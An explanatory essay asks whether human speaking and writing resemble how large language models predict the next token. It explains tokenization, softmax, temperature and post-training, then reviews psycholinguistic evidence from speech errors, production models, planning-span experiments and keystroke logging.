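# Do people write and speak the way large language models predict the next token?

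## What the question asks and how a language model writes

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely every possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such networks. They write by computing these probabilities, picking one piece, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. The idea is much older than large language models. In 1948, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested drawing words at random according to their probabilities, and the psychologists Miller and Selfridge did so in 1950, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) recount in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*.

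Now that the loop produces fluent prose on almost any subject, people ask whether something like it runs in the head when someone talks or types. The answer depends largely on what "like" means. Uttering one word after another doesn't show that a speaker is predicting, because an actor reciting a part does the same, and no one supposes that the actor is working out which word is likely to come next. To get further, we need to know fairly exactly what a model does and what its training rewarded.

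### One step of generation

Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and emits. Most tokens are whole words, and the rest are parts of words. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *running*, which may become *run* and *ning*. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without a technical background. The model receives a number for each token, not its spelling, which is why chatbots until recently miscounted the r's in *strawberry*.

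Each number picks out an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers (a vector) that stands for the token. At this point *bank* has the same embedding whether the text is about rivers or money. The network then passes the vectors through its layers, of which current models have from 12 to more than 100. Each layer updates the vector at every position in two steps. The first, attention, brings in information from the context. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the better a key matches the query, the more of the value at that key's position the layer mixes in. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The layer adds its results to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the original information stays available to later layers. By the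 last layer, as Barolo explains, the *bank* of "I went to the river bank" and the *bank* of "I deposited money at the bank" have very different embeddings, though they started with the same one.

The model then turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, including a negative one, so a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

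p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v))

Here s(w) is the score of token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. For example, a model with a vocabulary of only three words might give them scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the text "The cat sat on the ..."

| Next word | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| floor | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
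| roof | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 3.5 |

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Two times in three it will be *mat*. Always taking the top token makes the text generic and repetitive. Drawing freely from the full vocabulary produces weird sentences, because each odd token has a tiny probability but there are so many thousands of them that one turns up fairly often. Developers therefore adjust the probabilities. The most common method, Jurafsky and Martin write, is to divide every score by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of *mat* in the example to about 0.87, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.51.

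Suppose the draw gives *floor*. The program appends it, and the next step starts from "The cat sat on the floor" just as it would if a person had typed those words. The loop repeats until the program draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit. Engineers call this autoregressive generation, which means producing a sequence one unit at a time, with each unit conditioned on the units already produced. A chatbot can write that its last sentence was wrong, but the basic loop cannot go back and delete it. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the difficulty of revisiting earlier choices among the method's limitations.

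### Surprisal and cloze probability

The last column of the table gives each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given its context. The less probable the word, the higher its surprisal. Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits, so a word with a one-in-two chance has a surprisal of one bit, and a word with a one-in-four chance has two. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the text's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

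Long before language models existed, psychologists measured how predictable a word is by asking people to complete a text. The share of people who supply a given word is its cloze probability in that context. If 67 out of 100 people continue "The cat sat on the ..." with *mat*, then *mat* has a cloze probability of 0.67. A model's probability for the same word may differ, because it reflects patterns in an enormous body of text, while cloze probability reflects what people offer when they stop to think of an ending. If none of the 100 people offers *windowsill* or *glacier*, both have a cloze probability of zero, but a model can still rank them because softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

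### What training rewards

The network learns to produce these scores in training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run it over trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. At each position the network computes its probabilities, and the training program takes the surprisal of the token that came next as the error, or loss. The program then adjusts the network's weights so that the loss would have been slightly smaller. If the text had read "The cat sat on the roof", the loss in the toy example would have been 3.5 bits, and the adjustment would raise the score of *roof* and lower the other two. At the next position, the network continues from the word in the text, even if it had ranked another word higher. "Next-token prediction" describes the objective of this stage exactly.

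Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reprint a case in which an early model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation of the text, since lists of such requests exist. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two much larger models. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida and eventually to plant breeders' rights and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

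Post-training is the later training that rewards preferred or correct answers instead of matching existing text. It usually begins with instruction tuning, a transitional step that keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on requests paired with good responses. Preference training then changes the objective. People or other models compare responses, and the training makes responses like the better one more probable. Lambert stresses that this works on the response as a whole and not on the next token specifically. A newer method rewards correct answers to problems where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding.

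After post-training, the model still writes by the same loop of scores, softmax and a draw, but the probabilities mean something different. In a base model, 0.67 for *mat* is an estimate of how often texts continue that way, while in a post-trained model it is closer to a measure of how strongly training favored answers that continue that way. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two differ. It compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions trained on human preferences, using nine collections of text. The preference-trained versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token, even on the kind of chat data they had been tuned to produce, and further training on the test collections did not close the gap. On their own output, they gave the top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base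 models.

Later work measures this narrowing with a branching factor, the effective number of choices at each step. For the cat sentence it is about 2.3 rather than 3, because the three available words are not equally likely. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), post-training typically divides the branching factor by two to five, and sometimes cuts it from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

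Narrowing alone does not prove that the aim has changed. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) splits the drop by training stage. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the larger part, 42.3%, came with instruction tuning, which still uses the next-token objective, but in the 13-billion-parameter version preference training contributed more. The base model may also have been able to write this narrowly already, since a short opening in the style of a post-trained model was enough to make a base model's branching factor fall quickly. That fits Lambert's view that pretraining fixes most of what a finished model can do and post-training draws it out. It fits less well with The Argument's 2026 essay *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, which credits almost all of the intelligent behavior of chatbots to the work done after pretraining.

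How to describe a finished language model is partly a philosophical question. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare it to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner but is now a toy because its makers reworked it. They argue that post-training likewise turns a language model into something for answering questions or giving advice. They contrast this with the view of the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls it "an engineering fact" that a model does next-token prediction. Both views can be right, because they concern different things. Shanahan's remark is true of the output format of any autoregressive model, before or after post-training. The Play-Doh comparison is about what developers shaped the model to achieve, and "predicts the next token" describes that poorly once they reward the model for good answers.

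### How a person gets from a thought to a sentence

Psychologists usually describe speaking as a series of stages, and they describe writing in much the same way. The process begins with a message, which is what the speaker or writer intends to convey before putting it into words. For example, someone may want to warn a guest who is about to step on a sleeping cat. Formulation then turns the message into words, grammar, and sounds or letters. The speaker decides whether to say *cat* or the cat's name, whether to make a statement or shout, and how to order the words. The final stage is the physical movement of speaking or typing. People monitor what they produce throughout, and they may catch a mistake before it is out or stop halfway through a word to fix it. Researchers have long disputed how strictly the stages follow one another and how far ahead each one runs. The model's loop has no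 separate input for a message, because it receives only text. Something inside the network could still serve as a message, and researchers have to look inside to find out.

### Three ways of being alike

People and models could resemble each other in the order in which they produce language. On this reading a speaker settles each word on the strength of the words already out, with the later ones still open. Slips of the tongue are good evidence here, because a word that pops out too early must have been ready too early. Pauses help as well, and so do keystroke records of writers going back to change an earlier sentence. The mathematics of language models does not help. The standard equation,

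p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁),

is a theorem about probability, and it holds for texts however they came about, including a story whose author wrote the last line first. Machines do not have to work from left to right either. Modern language models are "by and large" autoregressive, writes Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, but there are exceptions. One is an experimental Google model that generates entire blocks of text simultaneously, which O'Donoghue and Flennerhag introduced in *DiffusionGemma*.

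People may also resemble language models in how they learn, acquiring language by getting better at predicting the next word. If so, readers should slow down at words with high surprisal, listeners' brains should show signs of a word before they hear it, and failed predictions should leave some lasting change in what a person knows. The last matters most, because a person could predict constantly without learning from it. Even clear evidence of this would mainly concern learning and comprehension, rather than speaking. A child might learn words by predicting what its parents will say, yet start from something it wants when it speaks. The comparison also depends on which stage of a model's training is meant, because pretraining and preference training have different objectives.

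The remaining candidate is internal computation, meaning whether brains and models go through similar steps to arrive at a word. Researchers study this by recording from brains, taking models apart, and checking whether people and models make the same mistakes. A common tool is the encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from features such as a language model's embeddings. Nastase and colleagues are enthusiastic about the parallel, but they caution that a good fit shows only that the embeddings capture something about the language that the brain activity also carries. It does not by itself show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm, and they point out that language models differ substantially from brains in circuitry, learning rule, objective and training material. They defend the narrower claim that both represent language as a population code, in which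 the information lies in the joint activity of many units and can be written as a vector. Two systems could share that format and still take different steps to reach the next word.

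## Slips of the tongue and the case for planning ahead, 1951 to 1989

In the early twentieth century, behaviorist psychologists explained sequences of action as chains of reflexes, in which each movement produces a sensation that triggers the next movement. In speech, by this account, saying one word triggers the next. An autoregressive language model has a somewhat similar design, because each token it emits becomes input for the next step.

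Karl Lashley, a neurophysiologist at Harvard, rejected the theory in 1951. He pointed out that people can keep moving when something interrupts their sensory feedback, and that some sequences are too fast for feedback to drive them, as Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2007) recount in *The problem of serial order in behavior*. In typing or playing an instrument, the gap between two strokes is often shorter than the time feedback from the first would take to trigger the second, according to *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior*.

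Lashley also drew evidence from mistakes, such as typing *lokk* for *look*. The instruction to double a letter was applied to the wrong letter, so it must have been separate from the letters. Lashley concluded that people usually carry out a sequence from a plan, and that the plan is hierarchical, with larger units governing smaller ones. Rosenbaum and colleagues see nothing mysterious in such a plan, which they describe as a memory for what is to come.

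The arguments about feedback count only against a chain that runs through the muscles and senses. If choosing one word directly prompted the choice of the next inside the head, feedback wouldn't limit the chain's speed. Epstein (2009), in *Why Private Events Are Associative*, still defends a version of this idea, arguing that every response is also a stimulus, including responses nobody else can observe. A language model doesn't wait for muscles either. The case for planning ahead therefore has to rest mostly on slips of the tongue.

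Lashley also argued from words that sound alike. He composed a sentence that begins "The mill-wright on my right thinks it right" and goes on to use *rite* and *write*. The same sound recurs with different meanings and different continuations, so the sound alone can't determine what follows. This rules out a chain in which each link depends only on the one before it. The argument doesn't apply to a modern language model, because it uses the whole preceding text.

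### Chomsky's argument and the length of the context

Noam Chomsky made a more formal case against word chains in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). He argued against the finite-state device, which has a fixed number of internal states. It produces a word, moves to another state, and produces the next word based only on that state. Shannon's word chains are finite-state devices. If each word depends on the two before it, the state is the last two words.

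English has paired words, such as *if* and *then* or *either* and *or*, that can have a whole sentence between them, and that sentence can contain another such pair. This nesting resembles a language whose only sentences are *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on, with as many *b*'s as *a*'s. If a device with ten states reads runs of one to eleven *a*'s, at least two of the runs, say those of four and seven, must leave it in the same state. From then on it cannot distinguish them, so if it allows four *b*'s after four *a*'s, it also wrongly allows four *b*'s after seven. A device with more states fails in the same way on longer runs. Chomsky concluded that no finite-state device can generate all the sentences of English and nothing else.

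The argument is mathematically sound, but it concerns memory, not the order of output. A device that keeps a list of open pairs can print a sentence strictly from left to right and still close every *if* with its *then*. The argument also matters little in practice for a model with a long context. A chain that uses only the previous two words soon loses the *if*, while an attention layer can use it directly from thousands of tokens away. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible contexts. Strictly speaking, the model is still a finite-state device, but no English sentence will exhaust that number. People reach their limit much sooner. Most readers lose track in *The rat the cat the dog chased bit died*, which has only two levels of nesting. Chomsky attributed such failures to the limits of memory and kept them out of the grammar.

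Another argument in the same book has not held up well. Chomsky observed that *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* is grammatical and that the same words in reverse order are not. Presumably neither string had ever occurred in English, so he inferred that a statistical model would assign both the same low probability. In 2000, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a fairly simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it assigned the grammatical version a probability about 200,000 times higher.

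The observation behind the formal argument still applies to modern models. Whether *then* should come next depends on the structure of the sentence, and very little on how many words have passed since *if*. A model that gets this right must keep track of the structure somehow, but its output alone doesn't show how. In 1963, Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller also objected that a child can't learn the values of a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds. Today's models learn far more parameters than that, so the objection no longer applies to machines, though it is still a reason to doubt that children learn in the same way.

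### What people get wrong when they speak

None of this shows what speakers actually do, so linguists went back to studying their mistakes. Rudolf Meringer had started collecting speech errors in Vienna in the 1890s, and his collection eventually reached an estimated 8,800. He noted each speaker's birth date, education and tiredness, and reportedly became the most unpopular man at the university. Fromkin tells this story in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* (1971) to explain why she recorded less. She and her colleagues and friends gathered more than 600 errors in English over three years. Garrett's *The Analysis of Sentence Production* (1975) used about 3,400 errors, which he and Stefanie Shattuck had collected mostly over three and a half years.

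| Type of slip | Intended | Spoken | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | cup of coffee | cuff of coffee | Fromkin |
| Perseveration | gave the boy | gave the goy | Fromkin |
| Sound exchange | keep a tape | teep a cape | Fromkin |
| Word exchange | a computer in our own laboratory | a laboratory in our own computer | Fromkin |
| Blend | lecture / lesson | lection | Garrett |
| Substitution | it's too heavy | it's too light | Garrett |
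| Exchange with stranded endings | getting your nose remodeled | getting your model renosed | Garrett |

Not all of these errors are evidence of planning. A perseveration repeats a sound the speaker has already said, which any chain theory would predict. A substitution like *light* for *heavy* shows that words with related meanings compete, whether or not the speaker has planned the rest of the sentence. Even an anticipation can be ambiguous, since *cup* might call up *coffee* by association alone. Exchanges are harder to explain without planning.

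A speaker who meant to say "Fancy getting your nose remodeled" instead said "Fancy getting your model renosed". The word *model* alone could be an ordinary wrong choice, because people do say "your model". But no one who had heard only "Fancy getting your model" would predict *renosed*, which isn't an English word. It makes sense only if the speaker still had *nose* left to say after *model* took its place, and had already prepared a position with *re-* before it and *-ed* after it. So at the moment of the slip, the speaker had at least two stems and part of a grammatical frame ready, but had not yet settled which stem went where.

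Other exchanges span more words. In "a laboratory in our own computer", *laboratory* came out four words early. Fromkin also recorded a speaker who meant to say that a fall in pitch occurs at the end of the sentence, but said "An end of the sentence occurs at the fall in pitch". The whole phrase "end of the sentence" moved forward, and *end* came out six words early.

The frame of a sentence stays in place when words or sounds move. When whole words trade places, nouns nearly always swap with nouns and verbs with verbs. Stress stays put too. In Fromkin's laboratory example, the main stress fell at the end of the phrase, as the speaker had intended, even though a different noun now stood there. Grammatical words and endings adjust to their new neighbors. Someone who meant "a current argument" said "an arrent curgument", with *an* correctly placed before the new vowel, so the *c* must have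 moved before the speaker settled the form of the article. Rosenbaum and colleagues give the case of a sports announcer who says "two out and one runs" and pronounces the misplaced *s* as a *z*, as *runs* requires, although it would have been an *s* sound in *outs*.

Fromkin proposed an order of events to explain these facts. The speaker generates a meaning, gives it a syntactic structure, sets the intonation, looks up the words, adjusts their forms to one another, and finally sends commands to the muscles. She called the scheme oversimplified. Still, if the speaker sets the intonation of a phrase before looking up its words, the speaker isn't building the phrase from one word to the next.

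Garrett distinguished two levels of planning. At the first, the speaker chooses words for their meaning and assigns them grammatical roles. Errors at this level can swap words that are far apart. At the second, the speaker puts word forms into their spoken positions, and errors swap sounds, mostly between nearby words. Errors in which stems swap and leave their endings behind also belong to the second level, which would explain why *nose* and *model* could trade places even though one is a noun and the other was serving as a verb.

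These slips show that speakers begin to consider some words before it is time to say them. Speakers could still resemble a language model in some ways, since the model's vectors might also carry information about words several tokens ahead.

### Slips collected by ear

Researchers collected most of this evidence by listening to people talk and writing down the errors they noticed. Fromkin admitted a "built-in fault" in her method, because she often could not write an error down and surely missed many others. She also worried that she wanted to hear certain kinds of slips, so she kept the unusual kinds only if other listeners had heard them or the speaker had corrected them. Garrett said he rarely noticed vowel errors that Shattuck picked up easily. A large share of his collection came from himself and his closest colleagues. According to TRU Pressbooks' account of speech production, critics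 of Dell's model suspect that listeners tend to place errors at the beginnings of words, which would inflate one of the best-known patterns in the data.

Recordings provide a check on the slips Fromkin collected. Donald Boomer and John Laver had found over a hundred slips on tape by 1968, and Fromkin saw no sharp differences between the kinds of errors they found and the kinds she did. Garnham, Shillcock and colleagues, in *Slips of the tongue in the London-Lund corpus of spontaneous conversation*, later listed the slips in a body of transcribed English conversation. Levelt (1993) gives 86 wrongly selected words and 105 other slips in 200,000 words of recorded speech, which is about one slip per thousand words, or one every six or seven minutes of steady talk.

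The biases matter a great deal for the proportions of different errors. Fromkin reports that most errors involve single sounds and that most of those are anticipations, but a collector who noticed different errors might have ranked them differently. The biases matter less for the case against chains, because one well-attested slip like *model renosed* is enough to show that a later word can be active early, although it can't show that this happens in every sentence.

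Another objection, from Butterworth (1981) in *Speech errors*, is that Fromkin's and Garrett's models have no place for slips that arise when two plans compete. Blends are the clearest example. Fromkin asked one speaker about the word "swindged" and learned that he had both *switch* and *changed* in mind. Speakers may prepare alternative words for the same position in a sentence, as well as words for later positions.

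### Dell's network

In 1986, the psychologist Gary Dell published a computer model that produced slips. Its network has nodes for words, for meaningful parts of words (morphemes), for sounds, and for features of sounds such as voicing. LibreTexts' *Speech Production Models* describes the links as weighted and two-way, so a word activates its sounds and the sounds activate the word. A sound has separate nodes for the beginning and the end of a syllable, so the *k* of *keep* may trade places with *tape*'s *t* but hardly ever with its *p*.

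Speaking begins with a plan, a row of words in grammatical slots. The word whose turn it is receives a strong boost of activation, and the words still to come receive a weaker one. Activation then spreads through the network in small time steps. At each step, a node keeps part of what it had and collects a share from its neighbors. In simplified form:

new activation = (1 − q) × old activation + p × (sum of the neighbors' activations)

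Here q is the rate of decay and p is the strength of the links. After a number of steps that depends on how fast the person is talking, the model puts the most active sound of the right kind into each slot. It then resets that sound's activation to zero so that the speaker doesn't immediately repeat it.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this produces an exchange. The current word has an activation of 1, and the other word, whether upcoming or just finished, has an activation of 0.4. The value of p is 0.3, the value of q is 0.2, and each turn lasts one step.

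| Moment | Activation of *k* | Activation of *t* | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of *keep* | 0.30 | 0.12 | *k* |
| Start of *tape*, after *k* came out correctly | 0.12 | 0.40 | *t* |
| Start of *tape*, after *t* came out too early | 0.36 | 0.30 | *k* |

Normally *k* is the most active sound at the start of *keep*. Occasionally, random variation pushes *t* above it, and the speaker says "teep". The reset then wipes out *t*'s activation, while *k* keeps its own because the speaker hasn't used it yet. This first error therefore causes the second: *k* is more active than *t* at the start of *tape*, and the speaker says "teep a cape".

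The two-way links lead to further predictions. *Keep* and *tape* share a final *p*. While the speaker is working on *keep*, that *p* sends some activation up to *tape*, which passes it down to *t* and makes the slip more likely. Fromkin cites Donald MacKay's similar finding that errors occur more often than expected by chance when a sound is repeated nearby. Speakers should also make more errors when they talk faster, because activation has less time to build up in the right places. And slips should form real words more often than expected by chance, because a string of sounds that matches a word receives activation from that word.

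Dell's network is a little like the last step of a language model, because both score many candidates and select one. But the scores in Dell's network come mostly from a plan containing the intended words, and the words already spoken contribute only leftover activation. In 1997, Dell and two colleagues had volunteers practice tongue twisters. With practice, the volunteers made fewer errors, and a larger share of the remaining errors were anticipations. This suggests that upcoming words influence fluent speech more than past words do.

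### Levelt's stages and the argument about feedback

Willem Levelt's 1989 book *Speaking* describes separate components for preparing a message, formulating it in words and articulating it. In formulation, the speaker first selects words by their meaning and grammar and fits them into a sentence, which Bock and Levelt (1994) call grammatical encoding, and then retrieves the words' sound forms. Speakers use their ordinary ability to understand speech to monitor both their inner speech and the words they then say aloud.

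The components work at the same time on different parts of the utterance. While speakers are saying the beginning, they can be finding sounds for the middle and still deciding how to end. In Levelt's account, speakers therefore plan ahead without having to plan the whole sentence before speaking. This is called incremental production, and it is probably the closest the classical theories come to a language model's token-by-token loop, except that each part of the utterance starts from a piece of the message.

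Both theories predict that people will sometimes misplace a sound or choose a word related in meaning to the one they intended, such as *light* for *heavy*. The theories differ on whether sounds can influence which word the speaker chooses. In Dell's network they can, through the upward links. In Levelt's system information flows only forward, so the speaker has chosen a word before its sounds become active.

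One test case is saying *rat* for *cat*, a slip that resembles the intended word in both meaning and sound. Such mixed errors are more common than they would be if similarity in meaning and similarity in sound acted independently. Feedback explains this easily, since *rat* gets activation both from the idea of a small animal and from the sounds it shares with *cat*. A defender of Levelt can answer that the monitor is more likely to miss an error that resembles the intended word in both ways.

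The preference for real words has the same two possible explanations. Bernard Baars, Michael Motley and Donald MacKay provoked slips in the laboratory in 1975. They had people silently read word pairs that began with *b* and *d*, such as *ball doze* and *bash door*, and then read aloud a pair with the order reversed, such as *darn bore*. Some said "barn door". Slips that made real words were more common than slips such as *bart doard* for *dart board*. Dell's two-way links would produce this preference. However, it disappeared when all the pairs on the list were nonsense, which seems to fit a monitor that adapts its standards to the task better. Dell found that the preference appeared only when people had a bit more time to respond, as expected if activation needs time to travel up and back down.

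Later experiments weakened the strictest form of Levelt's position without fully confirming Dell's. Robert Peterson and Pamela Savoy reported in 1998 that people about to name a picture of a couch were quicker to read the word *soda* aloud. Apparently the sounds of *sofa* had become active even though the speaker was going to say *couch*, so sounds can become active before word selection is finished. This is evidence that activation passes forward from words to sounds, but it doesn't show whether activation also passes back from sounds to words.

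For the comparison with language models, the two theories' agreement matters more than their dispute. In both, the speaker starts with a message, and parts of later words are active before the speaker has said the earlier ones.

### Catching mistakes

Speakers also notice their own errors. Bock and Levelt write that someone who says "wheels on meals" usually knows it at once. According to Portillo López's *Imperfect Language, Artificial Intelligence, and the Human Mind* (2025), Albert Postma estimated in 2000 that people correct more than half of their speech errors. In Postma's account, speakers monitor the message, their inner speech, and the sound of their own voice. Their corrections can also contain errors. One of Fromkin's speakers, aiming for "the third and surviving brother", said "the sird and", then "the bird", and finally "the third". The speaker had used the *s* of *surviving*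 too early, and then the *b* of *brother* in the failed correction.

Speakers, like language models, can correct a word they have already produced but can't delete it. Speakers can also stop a mistake before anyone hears it. In 1982, Motley, Carl Camden and Baars chose word pairs that would produce an obscenity if people swapped sounds between the words. People made these slips less often than harmless ones, but their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, still rose when they avoided them. They seem to have formed the embarrassing version internally and suppressed it. A language model's basic loop has no such check between drawing a token and adding it to the text, although the network could lower the probability of a bad token before the draw.

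### How far ahead speakers plan

Slips give only a rough idea of how far ahead people plan. In his collection of Dutch slips, Sieb Nooteboom found that a misplaced sound rarely came from more than seven syllables away. Fromkin's exchanges of words and phrases show that people can plan at least several words ahead. But slips are rare, and an occasional long jump is weak evidence of how far ahead people ordinarily plan. Experiments can measure that more directly by timing how long someone takes to start speaking.

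In 1978, Saul Sternberg and colleagues had people memorize a short list of words and say it as fast as possible on a signal. Each additional word delayed the start by about a hundredth of a second, although they knew the list in advance. The task is not much like conversation, but Rosenbaum and colleagues count the result among the evidence for plans, along with the finding that pauses within a sequence grow with the size of the next phrase.

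In 1999, Mark Smith and Linda Wheeldon asked people to describe pictures moving on a screen. People took longer to begin "The dog and the kite move above the house" than "The dog moves above the kite and the house". The words are nearly the same, but the first sentence opens with a phrase containing two nouns instead of one. Before speaking, people evidently did more work on the first phrase than on the rest of the sentence.

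In Antje Meyer's 1996 experiments, Dutch speakers described two objects with phrases such as "the arrow and the bag" while hearing a distracting word. A distractor related in meaning to either noun slowed them down, so they must already have been choosing both. A distractor that sounded like the first noun sped them up, but one that sounded like the second had no effect. It looks as though they had selected both words by meaning but prepared the sounds of only the first. That fits the two levels in Garrett's and Levelt's accounts, and it means that how far ahead people plan depends on whether one counts the words they have chosen or the sounds they have prepared.

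Some experiments found even shorter planning spans, which favor the word-by-word view. Zenzi Griffin (2001) had people describe three pictured objects in sentences of the form "The A and the B are above the C". If they had chosen all the names in advance, they should have started later when the second or third object was hard to name, but they didn't. They looked at each object shortly before naming it, and looked longer at the difficult ones. In an earlier study, Griffin and Kathryn Bock found that speakers looked at an object a little under a second before naming it. These speakers could see the whole scene, so they may well have had a message for the entire sentence, but they seem to have picked the words nearly one at a time.

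Even this differs from starting afresh after every word. Portillo López cites an estimate by Peter Indefrey and Levelt that a speaker needs about 600 milliseconds to go from an idea to saying a single word. A speaker who finished each word before starting to prepare the next would manage about 100 words a minute. Ordinary conversation is considerably faster, so speakers must prepare ahead while they talk, if only by a word or so.

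How far ahead people plan also depends on the situation. Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets (2002) asked people to speak the answers to addition problems as part of a sentence. When there was no hurry, people planned the whole answer before speaking, so harder problems delayed the start but did not slow the speech. Under a deadline, they began earlier and did some of the arithmetic while talking.

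Speakers also don't always prepare words in the order they say them. *Back to the Future* (Upadhye and Futrell, 2025) cites several studies in which planning followed the grammatical relations between words. In one of these, Shota Momma, Robert Slevc and Colin Phillips (2016) tested speakers of Japanese, where the verb comes last. Speakers appeared to choose the verb before saying its object, but not before saying its subject. The verb was the next content word in both cases, but an object is grammatically tied more closely to the verb than a subject is.

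## How people plan, pause and revise when they write, from 1980

Writers can stop in the middle of a word without keeping anyone waiting, reread what they have written, and delete a sentence before anyone else sees it. They therefore have more freedom than speakers to depart from the order in which a language model produces text.

### The Hayes and Flower model

In 1980, the psychologist John R. Hayes and the rhetoric scholar Linda Flower proposed a model of writing that researchers still use as a starting point. Their paper *Writing as Problem Solving* divides the work into planning, translating and reviewing. Planning covers generating ideas, organizing them and setting goals. Translating turns the plan into sentences, and reviewing means reading the text and editing it. All three draw on the writer's long-term memory, the assignment, the intended audience and the text so far.

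A component called the monitor controls which process runs when. It is a list of if-then rules, with the most urgent first. Under the top rules, a writer edits new language that has just come to mind and generates ideas from new information. Four rules further down choose the next goal, and these differ between writers. In one version, the writer polishes each sentence before considering the next, while in another, the writer plans the entire essay before writing the first sentence. The model therefore doesn't require people to plan, write and revise in that order.

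The evidence came from transcripts of people thinking aloud. Each participant opened an envelope that gave a topic and an audience, then wrote for about an hour while saying whatever came to mind. The writers often stated goals. One, facing a hostile audience, decided to humor them. Another had planned to argue that women should be able to limit the size of their families, but dropped the point halfway through because her readers wouldn't share that view. Writers could break off from anything to edit, even in the middle of a sentence, as when one said "that's the wrong word".

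The most useful case for the comparison with language models is a writer called Wendy. Her first draft went straight from the first sentence to what became the seventh. While editing, she decided that readers would have trouble with the jump, so she wrote a small essay between the two. Sentence 6 leads to sentence 7 in the finished text, but Wendy wrote sentence 7 first.

Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025) point out in *The KLiCKe Corpus* that thinking aloud may disrupt the writing, and that asking people afterwards relies on their memory. People can also report only what they notice, and finding an ordinary word usually happens too quickly to notice. The transcripts are therefore good evidence that writers have goals and go back to earlier sentences, but poor evidence of how a writer gets from one word to the next.

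Hayes (2012), in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, removed the monitor and the separate processes for planning and reviewing from his earlier model. He came to see outlining and revising as uses of the whole writing process, because even writing an outline involves having ideas, putting them into words and getting them onto the page. He also added motivation, working memory and transcription, the physical work of handwriting or typing. He had once assumed that transcription was automatic in adults, but experiments showed that having to write in capitals could make it a burden. Hayes also notes that people thinking aloud often produce more language than they write down. They reject some sentences before writing them, so even a complete record of the page leaves out part of the drafting.

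### Timing every key

Keystroke logging doesn't require writers to talk while they write. A program records every key press and mouse action, along with the time and cursor position, so the log keeps text that the writer later deleted. Tian and colleagues used keystroke logging to collect about 5,000 argumentative essays by adults in the United States.

Researchers have often counted any gap of at least two seconds as a pause. A burst is a stretch of typing without a long pause or a revision. Roeser and Torrance, in *Flow in mind, flow in fingers*, object that a fixed threshold ignores differences in typing skill and in where the gap falls. They prefer to treat the gaps as a mixture of two kinds:

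f(t) = (1 − h) × F(t) + h × H(t)

Here f(t) is the distribution of all gaps, F(t) is the distribution of gaps limited only by finger speed, H(t) is the distribution of gaps where something else holds the writer up, and h is the share of gaps that are hesitations of this second kind. The data determine h, so nobody has to choose a cutoff.

Chukharev, Roeser and Torrance (2025), in *Lookback supports semi-parallel, just-in-time processing in second language written composition*, applied this method to 39 students, whose eye movements they also tracked. The students wrote one essay in English, their first language, and one in Spanish. These are the results for English:

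| Position in the text | Gaps with a hesitation | Average hesitation | Gaps with a look back at the text | Keystrokes followed by an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a sentence | 78% | 1.37 s | 34% | 15% |
| Before a word | 53% | 0.43 s | 4% | 7% |
| Within a word | 8% | 0.27 s | 0.3% | 5% |

When writers typed fluently, the gap between keystrokes lasted about 0.15 seconds. Hesitations were longer and more common at boundaries between larger units of text, which seems to suggest that writers stop, plan the next stretch, type it, and stop again. But about a fifth of the sentences began without any hesitation. In an earlier study that Chukharev and colleagues cite, 71% of the gaps before sentences lasted less than a second.

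Roeser, Conijn and colleagues (2025), in *Typing in tandem*, tested the stop-and-plan account on six sets of keystroke data, with more than 5 million keystrokes from 967 people according to the slides *General stages of language planning*. The mixture of two kinds of gap predicted the data better than a single distribution in all six sets. Around half of the gaps at word and sentence boundaries were close to 0.15 seconds, whereas people asked to type a single noun in an experiment take roughly a second to start. The writers must therefore have prepared the next words while still typing the previous ones, the same overlap that Levelt described in speech.

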